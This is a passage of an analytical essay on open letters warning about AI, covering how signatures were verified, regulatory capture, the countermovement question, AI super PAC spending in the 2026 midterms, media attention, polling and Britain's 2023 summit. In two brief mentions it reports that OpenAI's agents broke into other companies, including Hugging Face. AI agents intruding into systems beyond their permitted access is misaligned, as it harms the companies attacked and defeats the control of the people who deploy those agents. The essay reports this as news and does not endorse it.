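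Of the 1,134 signatories on the copied list, 267 (about 24%) were anonymous. Readers have to trust the organisers that these are real employees who each signed once. People may hide their names because they fear for their jobs, and some of them may have the most to lose. But anonymous signatures are much less persuasive because readers can't see who is vouching for the letter.

Anyone could add a name to the pause letter in its first days, and reporters found people on the list who had never signed, including LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute stopped displaying new signatures while it checked them, and said that it had verified those near the top directly. Struckman and Kupiec wrote in May 2023 that the letter had more than 50,000 signatures, whereas Gizmodo gave a figure of more than 33,000 in 2025. The first figure probably counts everyone who filled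 in the form and the second only the names that passed the checks, though that is a guess. The few hundred verified experts matter more than either total, because a large number of strangers signing a web form is weak evidence of expert opinion.

The Center for AI Safety was stricter. It made signatories confirm a work email address and published only the names of people it judged prominent enough. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 of them on the first day. That is a reliable count of real people, but it cannot measure how many experts shared the concern, because the organisers chose whom to accept. A list of companies has a different flaw. The open-weights letter counts Microsoft and a tiny startup as one signatory each, and it lists GitHub and Red Hat separately from their owners, Microsoft and IBM.

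### Do companies warn in order to shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want to be regulated, because rules can keep newcomers out. Bruce Yandle later gave the classic example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly supported them because they removed legal competition. Andreessen applied the story to AI in June 2023, days after the extinction statement, describing some of the people warning about AI as sincere and others as bootleggers. That October LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, which Hassabis denied. In 2025 Sacks, then a White House adviser, made the same charge against Anthropic.

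Licensing can favour large AI companies over small ones. Suppose that a licence to train a model costs $10 million in testing and legal fees. A company that spends $1 billion on training can easily afford that, while a startup with $5 million cannot. Altman asked the Senate for licences two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. Amodei's later proposals include action against large-scale distillation, which would protect Anthropic from cheaper models trained on its outputs. They also include safety tests that would apply to open rivals too. OpenAI helped to word the pacing letter, so the employees' petition was not wholly independent of an employer with an interest in the result.

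The positions companies took in 2026 also fit the charge fairly well, since a slowdown that preserves the existing order benefits the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were ahead, supported tools for slowing down. Meta, which was trying to catch up, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and no SpaceX staff were on the list.

But people at the leading labs are also the first to see what the newest models do, so sincere alarm would produce much the same division. People who signed against their employer's interest help to separate the two explanations. Zhao and his colleagues at Meta are the clearest examples. Schulman, chief scientist of a smaller company, Thinking Machines, is another. He wrote that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

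The extinction statement would also be an odd way to pursue regulatory capture, because its signatories request no rule. Whether a rule shuts out newcomers depends mainly on its threshold. In the example above, a licence required only for training runs costing over $1 billion would cost the startup nothing. In the Senate, Altman said that new law should not stop smaller companies and open-source projects from innovating. He might have said that to look reasonable, but a company set on excluding small rivals would have little reason to ask for their exemption. The pacing letter's signatories are concerned with the frontier, where most of the burden would fall on their own employers.

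The charge is also hard to apply to Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who signed stricter texts than the companies did and had no AI lab to protect. In Yandle's terms they are the Baptists, the sincere advocates his account requires, so their sincerity does not clear the companies. Rosman, for instance, told Struckman and Kupiec that the largest models did not need to be publicly accessible. He teaches at a university in Johannesburg and gains nothing from such a rule, but a company that sells access to closed models might. That gain would not prove that the danger is invented, just as fire is a real danger even though sprinkler makers benefit from fire safety rules.

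### Do the benefit letters serve their signatories' sales?

Critics of the industry also accuse the open-weights letter's signatories of self-interest, and almost every kind of business on the list would plausibly benefit from openness. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and open models let many more organisations run one. Cloud companies rent them the machines, and investors hold shares in startups that would otherwise have to pay OpenAI or Anthropic for access. Several signatories, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, make their money by hosting open models for customers. Others, including Uber, DoorDash and Zoom, mainly buy AI and would benefit from lower prices.

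Critics accuse Meta of self-interest more often than any other company. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's September post as part of an effort to stop anything that would keep Meta from catching up. Fortune also discussed his August essay alongside Meta's struggle to match OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In that essay, he wrote that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so power would shift to large institutions if those labs led, but he did not discuss how Meta's own business model might distort AI. PPC Land pointed out that he never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for its computing.

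The charge does less to explain why OpenAI and Google signed the open-weights letter, since they sell access to closed models and lose business when free ones improve. They may have signed to avoid the kind of criticism Anthropic received when it stayed out and people accused it of wanting a ban. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla, both nonprofits, also signed. Neither sells chips, though technology companies provide much of the Linux Foundation's money. Mozilla had argued for openness long before companies sold chatbots.

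Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to separate interest from conviction. Its business is hosting open models, so any restriction on them would hurt it. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company that July, and it had used open models to repair the damage. It therefore had both a commercial reason to sign and a good argument from its own experience, and its signature doesn't show which one decided the matter.

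## Is the opposition to the warning letters a countermovement?

The signatories' motives do not decide whether the opposition to the warning letters is a countermovement, because a countermovement can include companies acting from self-interest as well as people acting from conviction. Meyer and Staggenborg's three conditions for a countermovement concern the movement's success, the interests it threatens and the allies its opponents can find. Opponents of AI rules organised in Europe in 2023, in California in 2024 and in Washington from 2025, and the conditions fit some of these episodes better than others.

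| | Europe, 2023 | California, 2024 | Washington, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of success | Parliament adds duties for foundation models, 14 June | State Senate passes an AI safety bill, 21 May | New York legislature passes a safety bill in June 2025; US Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws in July |
| Interests threatened | Companies that make or build on foundation models | Large developers, and startups that build on open models | AI developers and their investors |
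| Official allies | French, German and Italian governments | Democrats in Congress, then the governor | The president and his advisers |
| Response | Executives' letter, 30 June | Startup founders' letter in June, company lobbying until August | Leading the Future, August 2025 |

### Success, interests and allies

The European executives wrote to oppose a draft law, the AI Act, sixteen days after the Parliament voted on it. The warning letters deserve little credit for that vote. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter, and many of the campaigners who wanted it stronger were digital rights groups that had no part in either warning letter of 2023.

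California best fits the condition about success. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. A month after the state Senate passed it, the startup investor Y Combinator published a letter against it from well over a hundred founders. Meta, Google and OpenAI also objected. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that within fifteen months Sam Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against "a minor safety provision". Unlike the extinction statement he signed in between, which made no demands of OpenAI, the bill would have placed legal requirements on the company.

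The industry's allies in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. Weeks later, a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. This timing fits the theory, but the founders might have launched the network that summer even if the Senate had voted the other way. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the new committees followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The founders had just seen that method work, and the next election was fifteen months away.

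The rules would not have bound everyone who organised against them. California's bill mainly concerned models that cost more than $100 million to train, which hardly any startup could afford. The founders still felt threatened, though indirectly, because they feared that developers would stop releasing the open models they built on. The interest is plainer in Washington. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) adds that its backers also wanted to punish lawmakers who push state rules.

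Opponents found allies in all three places. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties. In California, the allies came from the same party as the bill's author, Scott Wiener. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress spoke against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In Washington, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes President Trump pressing Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of one political group, Innovation Council Action, include executives at David Sacks's venture capital firm and an apparent consultant who oversees Vice President Vance's relationships with donors. These ties make it hard to separate the opposition from the government.

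### Friendlier venues and borrowed words

Opponents changed venue after most of their defeats, as Meyer and Staggenborg would expect. European companies that lost in the Parliament turned to national governments. OpenAI opposed California's bill, arguing that Congress, not a state, should deal with the risks of frontier models. When Congress refused to override the states, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge their laws in court, and the industry's donors turned to elections.

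The warning side also changed venues. The pause letter addressed the labs first and governments second. Campaigners later took their case to state legislatures, and by 2026 they had their own super PACs. But company lobbyists have long sought out sympathetic officials without being called a countermovement, so changing venues is weak evidence that the opposition is one.

The opposition's borrowing of words is more distinctive. The pause letter asked governments for a moratorium on training large models, and in 2025 the industry's allies asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws. *Failing the Future*, a spring 2026 essay by Leicht, describes how they then began to ask for a "national framework" instead. Leicht, a policy writer who wants the industry to compromise, thinks many of its proposals selectively endorsed ideas from people who favour regulation. OpenAI went further with a blueprint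 that included transfer payments and shorter working weeks.

Tactics also spread from one side to the other. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, launched some months after Leading the Future to counter it, so in this case the supporters of regulation were the ones responding. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

The two sides' advertisements are a reason to doubt that the industry was trying to build a movement. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018), a study of protest and US Senate elections, argues that countermovement organisations bring out opposing voters by presenting a movement's likely victory as a threat to them. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having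 "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan gives voters a reason to fear AI regulation. Committees that advertise this way are trying to influence the people elected, which is closer to lobbying than to building a movement.

### Accelerationists, protesters and their funders

The nearest thing to a movement in favour of faster AI is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. It began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter. Its best-known advocate, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computing startup. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and provided much of the early funding for AI safety. Accelerationists argue that life, markets and technology all follow a physical tendency to capture and use more energy,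 and that people should help this tendency along instead of resisting it.

Effective accelerationism is older than the warning letters, which makes it a good example of what Zald calls a latent countermovement. The letters gave its followers something to oppose. Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 names Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas of the enemy, so it rejects both the organisers of the extinction statement and critics such as Gebru. Accelerationists have few formal organisations, so Oldenburg and Papyshev chose a single investor's manifesto to represent them. Money came later from a few people, including Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who each gave Leading the Future $25 million.

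The warning side had rich backers well before that. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $660 million on paper. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the Center for AI Safety millions.

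Groups that protest in the street are much smaller. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the spring of 2023, forbids its members to do anything illegal. Stop AI, an American group, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes activists who went on hunger strike in 2025, including Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI's American branch, said its protests were small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

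### Money and results in the 2026 midterms

The congressional election of 3 November 2026 was the first US general election in which AI money played a large part. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $72.3 million for or against candidates. Those that favour lighter rules spent $27.9 million, and those on the other side spent $44.4 million. A tracker run by the writer Molly White puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

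| Networks | Aim | Money from | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one federal rulebook | Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Won mostly in safe seats, lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina |
| Public First | Binding safeguards | Anthropic staff; Anthropic itself gave $40 million to a linked nonprofit | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
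| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Make AI money toxic for candidates | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The industry's side spent less on candidates than the side it opposed, although it had announced far more money. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. The gap between fundraising and spending on candidates may come partly from unpaid pledges and from spending that did not name a candidate. Anthropic's money is similarly hard to classify. Sledge reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, but such a gift can still free other money for campaigning.

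The race that drew the most AI money was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety bill. Safety-minded super PACs spent $19 million on his behalf, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same rules. Months earlier, Leicht had noted that the attacks were raising Bores's profile and attracting money to his campaign, and had predicted that people would keep arguing about what the spending achieved.

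After that the industry became cautious. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the two main networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts South Carolina as the network's only competitive race. Gage also counts House races in Montana and North Carolina, where the network's candidates lost too.

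These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Public First offers a rough test, since it backed candidates of both parties for the same reason. Its Democrats won, including Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed bill, while most of its Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money. The two anti-industry groups claimed eleven defeats, but these involve only ten people because both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, whose loss a Democratic wave cannot explain.

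The fear that the money inspires matters as much as the seats it wins. Crypto's Fairshake gained influence because legislators believed it could end their careers. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake maintained that belief mostly by backing favourites. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, after choosing a public fight in New York that ended badly. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's committees less as a result.

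### Did the protesters make the pacing letter look moderate?

If the radical flank effect helped the warning side in 2026, officials or the public found the employees' request reasonable partly because other people were demanding a halt. PauseAI had campaigned for a halt for three years, and Stop AI's members had gone further. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes the proposal as an awkward fit with traditional AI safety groups.

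Some signatories did use the contrast, including Ball and Amodei, who both said that pacing did not mean stopping. But describing yourself as moderate doesn't necessarily make others more willing to listen. The employees were also credible because they knew about models that nobody outside the labs had seen, and the break-in at Hugging Face a week earlier had made the danger concrete.

Experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022 give reason to doubt that PauseAI had this effect. People supported a moderate group more when a radical group in the same movement used extreme tactics, but not when it only had a radical agenda. PauseAI has a radical agenda but uses lawful tactics. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the extreme tactics in the experiments, but few officials or voters are likely to have noticed them.

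Several kinds of evidence could settle the question:

- Researchers could show one random group of people the pacing letter alone and another group the letter after a report on Stop AI, then compare how reasonable each finds it.
- Following Haines, they could check whether donations to moderate groups rose after radical protests.
- Letters, diaries or interviews might show that officials agreed to meet the employees in order to avoid dealing with people who wanted a halt.

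No such evidence has appeared for the pacing letter. Outside AI, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, credits Insulate Britain's unpopular roadblocks with raising the profile of home insulation and so helping more moderate groups gain ground. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence can also "bring the whole movement down". In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone said to be a senior member of Stop AI. The group condemned violence, but an opponent could use the incident against everyone who warns about AI.

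The industry also has a radical flank, and the evidence leans towards this one harming its own side. Leicht calls Leading the Future's donors the "bruisers and zealots" that every movement needs, but argues that their attack on Bores, a moderate, united his supporters and left other technology-minded politicians exposed. Leicht advises the industry's moderates to raise their own money.

### The case against the label

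Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says AI companies are following the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries, which have long paid for lobbyists and campaigns. It counts over $180 million in political donations before the midterms from AI companies, including Anthropic, and from executives and investors. On this account, the spending is an established practice that needs no further explanation. Corporate money alone does not rule out a countermovement, since Brulle and Aronczyk apply the term to oil companies and their allies. But opponents of climate policy also included ranchers and miners, and gun rights groups have dues-paying members. The AI industry's committees have donors, and effective accelerationism has online followers, but no source shows either group bringing large numbers of people to meetings or to the polls.

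The public mostly sided against the letters' opponents. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats, while well-funded groups in favour of faster AI struggled to win.

A countermovement also needs a movement to oppose, and elites lead much of the warning side. Professors, executives and wealthy donors organised or signed most of its letters, and a company valued in the hundreds of billions pays for part of its political work. White told WYSU (2026), a public radio station, that the quarrel between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", but this leaves out the unions, parents and local residents who have campaigned against AI for their own reasons. These groups are the closest thing in this dispute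 to a mass movement, but few of them began with the warning letters.

Some actors have not stayed on one side. OpenAI endorsed the pacing letter while its president, Brockman, and his wife were among Leading the Future's largest donors. Altman said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Andreessen has consistently opposed restriction since 2023, and Meta has been nearly as consistent, but OpenAI has supported some rules and resisted others.

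The term "countermovement" therefore fits some of the opposition better than the rest. The California campaign and the founding of Leading the Future meet Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions, and effective accelerationism supplies the larger values that help opposition to last. The opposition lacks the body of ordinary supporters that gun rights groups have. The term fits the European executives of 2023 less well, because they were a trade lobby that published a letter.

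### Two other readings

In 1988 the American political scientist Paul Sabatier offered a different way to describe such conflicts. The unit in his advocacy coalition framework is a coalition of legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share beliefs about a policy and coordinate their work for a decade or more. They change their tactics easily, their policy beliefs slowly and their basic values hardly ever.

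Sabatier's account explains the role of officials better than countermovement theory does. Meyer and Staggenborg treat politicians as allies outside the movement, but Sacks, an investor who advised the president and then went back to criticising regulators, was a full member of his coalition throughout. Sabatier's account also explains divided companies better. Its coalitions are made up of individuals, so Meta's chief scientist can share a coalition with Anthropic's staff while Zuckerberg belongs to another. The warning side's move from "pause" to "pace" looks like a change of tactics, with its view of the danger unchanged.

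The framework is less useful on timing, because shared beliefs do not explain why Leading the Future appeared in August 2025 rather than a year earlier, or why Public First followed within months. Countermovement theory explains both. Sabatier also wanted at least ten years of evidence, but the AI letters cover less than four.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare visions of the future instead of organisations, using texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andreessen, and Gebru's institute, DAIR. They find that all three texts present AI's course as nearly fixed unless people accept the author's remedy: a global "off switch", free markets, or power for the communities that AI harms, respectively. This accounts for why Gebru and her colleagues oppose both the warning letters and the accelerationists, which is hard to explain with any two-sided theory.

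This approach also helps explain changes in official language. Biden's 2023 order used the amount of computation in training as a trigger for regulation, which fits the view that more powerful models are more dangerous. Trump's 2025 order described AI as a race that America must win. But Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether such visions reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other route. Their approach therefore cannot explain who wins or where the money went.

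Three visions may also be too few. Gage divides American AI politics into six factions, including left-wing populists who care mainly about who controls AI and Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies. Those two factions joined forces against data centres, but neither shares the investors' hopes, the safety campaigners' fear of extinction, or DAIR's academic language.

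## Did the letters change what the press, the public and governments paid attention to?

The organisers of the two warning letters of 2023 wanted above all to change what people could discuss, so attention is a fair test of them. The test is hard to apply because each prominent warning came out amid other news about AI.

| Letter | Other news in the same weeks |
|---|---|
| Pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, in the main news from 28 March | OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March |
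| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May, company heads met officials at the White House on 4 May, and Sam Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May |
| Pacing letter, 28 July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into other companies, and Nvidia published the open-weights letter on 24 July |

### Separating a letter from the news around it

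Researchers often use an interrupted time series to test whether an event changed an existing trend. They measure the trend before the event, extend it forward, and compare the extension with what happened.

Suppose a newspaper prints 10, 12, 14 and 16 stories about AI risk in the four weeks before a letter, and 30, 28, 26 and 24 in the four weeks after.

| Week | Stories printed | Forecast from the old trend | Difference |
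|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 6 | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| 7 | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| 8 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The weekly number of stories was already growing by two each week before the letter. Compared with the forecast, which continues that growth, there were 24 extra stories in the four weeks after the letter, half of them in the first week and none by the fourth. A simple before-and-after comparison gives 14 extra stories a week, or 56 in all, because the average rose from 13 a week to 27, but it counts the existing growth as an effect of the letter.

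The number of stories in week *t* is 8 + 2*t* + 12*D* − 4*D*(*t* − 5), where *D* is 0 before the letter and 1 afterwards. The 12 is the jump in level and the −4 is the change in trend. Real counts don't fall exactly on straight lines, so researchers estimate the four numbers by regression and give each a margin of error.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affected coverage in week 5. If OpenAI had released a new model that week, the researcher would still calculate 24 extra stories and attribute them all to the letter. As a comparison, the researcher might also count stories about AI companies' share prices, which a new model would increase but a letter about risk should not. If those stories jump too, the new model probably explains part of the rise.

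### The press

None of the large studies of AI in the news isolates the effect of a letter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles published on 18 popular English-language news sites between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023. The monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 842 in the six months after it.

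Their software also labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the label for warnings became about three times as common. Two people then read 400 sentences with danger labels. Both judged that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it.

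Some of those warnings must come from reports of the pause letter, which appeared in the last third of the second period. But comparing two half-years cannot show whether the warnings increased in December or at the end of March. Much of the increase concerned fraud and other misuse of chatbots, which neither letter was mainly about. References to broad or unspecified threats, which are closer to the letters' language, also roughly doubled.

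Weekly counts of news coverage are better suited to the question. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted 24,827 articles from 703 outlets by topic. Coverage of regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May 2023, which they tentatively link to the White House meeting. Hinton's departure from Google was also recent news. The peak came nearly six weeks after the pause letter reached the press and three weeks before the extinction statement, so it is hard to attribute to either. But Xian and colleagues found their articles by searching for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", so they would have missed any story about extinction that used none of those terms.

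*Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) comes closest to testing the effect of one letter. It covers posts from the two weeks before and after 28 March 2023. The data begin the day after GPT-4 came out, so the baseline is a fortnight of unusual excitement about AI. The paper also examines the mood of the discussion and its most influential participants, which does not show how much attention people paid to AI's dangers.

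Opinion pages are a useful check on attention because editors choose what to print and writers choose what to argue. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term or existential risks, and 32 as not mainly about risk. After ChatGPT's launch, articles about short-term risks increased much more than articles about long-term ones. None of the 14 pieces by politicians or the 15 by academic computer scientists argued about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces. The sample is small and comes from one country, but it gives no sign that the letters displaced discussion of other dangers.

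The idea that AI might end humanity was also in the newspapers long before 2023. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017, and about 200 in British newspapers. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also older than the extinction statement, since Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in 2014. University of Manchester researchers found this comparison, or a similar one with climate change, in all three newspapers they studied (*Less hype, more drama*). The extinction statement may have made the nuclear comparison more common.

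Existential risk remained a small part of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts news about AI's negative impacts by type. Existential risks appeared in 6.7% of the North American sample and 9.0% of the European sample. Societal risks appeared in 50.9% of the North American sample.

Any effect on tone would be even harder to find. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis on 14,752 American articles, compared coverage in the month before and the month after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Coverage became significantly more negative only after GPT-3. If the launch of ChatGPT had no clear effect on the tone of coverage as a whole, an open letter probably would not either. The letters could still have increased the number of stories without changing their tone.

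Observers at the time disagreed about the coverage. Struckman and Kupiec called the public reaction to the pause letter "explosive". CNN (2023) complained on the day of the extinction statement that newsrooms had treated it as "just another headline", and that some major sites had left it off their homepages. A week later, *Q&A* (2023) in CJR, a magazine for journalists, discussed AI as an existential story. The assessments differ partly because they apply different standards. CNN compared the coverage with what a credible warning of extinction would deserve, and almost any amount of coverage would fall short of that.

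Techdirt's *2023*, a critic's review of that year's "AI panic", takes the opposite view. It traces a contest for alarming headlines from a February *New York Times* article about Microsoft's Bing chatbot to *TIME*'s June cover, "The End of Humanity". That contest started before either letter, but the letters gave it respectable material.

### The public

Pollsters asked Americans about the pause within weeks. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports that the polling company YouGov tried three wordings and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. Elsey and Moss, of the American think tank Rethink Priorities, ran their own poll on 14 April 2023. They told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one of YouGov's versions gave a figure of more than 1,000. They also added a short objection from other technology leaders. Support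 fell to 51%, with 25% opposed. The objection alone cannot explain the gap, because one of YouGov's versions also included an objection and still found 60% support.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports higher support for a pause, 69.1%, on another YouGov question that included the arguments for it. When the question included the critics' arguments instead, support was still 65.9%.

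Rethink Priorities polled Americans again on 2 and 3 June, immediately after the extinction statement. According to its report, the 2,407 respondents read that statement and 59% agreed with it, but some later papers wrongly attribute the 59% to the pause letter. The think tank's press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), compares the two polls. It reports that 51% supported the pause and 58% supported the extinction statement.

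| Poll | Date | Sample | Statement or proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, three wordings | By mid-April 2023 | US adults | Pause on some AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Elsey and Moss | 14 April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Pause on some AI development | 51% | 25% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | Extinction statement (agreement) | 59% | 26% |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Extinction statement (agreement) | 70% | Not given |

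The July figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). It does not show that agreement grew over the summer, because the AI Policy Institute's sample consisted of voters, and agreement depends heavily on who answers. The same article cites a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement. Among the 89 people surveyed for the article before and after a public event on the subject, 93% agreed beforehand.

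None of these polls has a baseline from before the pause letter. The best available comparison is between Rethink Priorities' April and June polls, taken before and after Hinton's departure, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement. These prominent warnings hardly affected how much people worried. In April, 72% of respondents worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and in June 68% did. If one person were picked at random from each poll, the June respondent would be the more worried 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

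People could agree with the extinction statement and still think extinction unlikely. The most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean 26%. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 36% said other problems mattered more, especially climate change.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before publishing it. In the survey, 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or wanted nobody to build it at all, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute wrote the answer options, and people responded before the statement was published, so the result shows that the public was receptive but not whether the statement had any effect.

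Search data suggest that the letters prompted few people to look further. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both 2023 letters and the British summit that followed. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers and adults who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Google publishes only relative figures, so a line near zero may still represent many thousands of searches. Even so, searches for "AI regulation" rose after reports of individual deaths but not after statements signed by Nobel laureates. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was also the theme least likely to mobilise them.

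Support for developing AI has since fallen modestly. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024, still being updated) describes a survey that has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30, which is still mildly in favour.

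Jones also used a method related to the interrupted time series, in which software estimates when the trend changed instead of testing a date the researcher supplies. By this estimate, support rose by 0.41 points a year until about 18 April 2025 and then fell by 0.98 points a year. The standard error was 19 days, so the turn probably came between mid-March and late May. No prominent letter appeared in those weeks, and the red-lines call and the superintelligence statement came months after the decline had begun. Jones fitted only one turning point, so the analysis could have missed a smaller effect from either of those two documents. Party politics may explain part of the change. Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress.

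### Governments in 2023

The best evidence that the letters influenced officials comes from Britain. On 29 March 2023, just after the pause letter reached the news, the British government published an AI plan that favoured light rules. By November it was hosting a summit at Bletchley Park on AI's most extreme dangers.

On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and the joint account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The extinction statement, which all three executives signed, came out six days later. The next day Sunak said publicly that his government was looking carefully at reports that AI posed such a risk. Nerlich recounts that in early June one of Sunak's advisers said AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Within days Sunak announced the summit, and *The Times* reported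 that the United States would join it to rein in "existential" AI risk.

Sunak responded publicly to the extinction statement, but he had heard the same warning from some of its signatories in a private meeting before they signed it. Britain was also unusually ready for the warning, because a research centre at Cambridge had been studying existential risks since 2012. A summit of some kind might well have happened without the statement. The statement most likely helped by giving Sunak a public reason to act quickly on something he was already considering.

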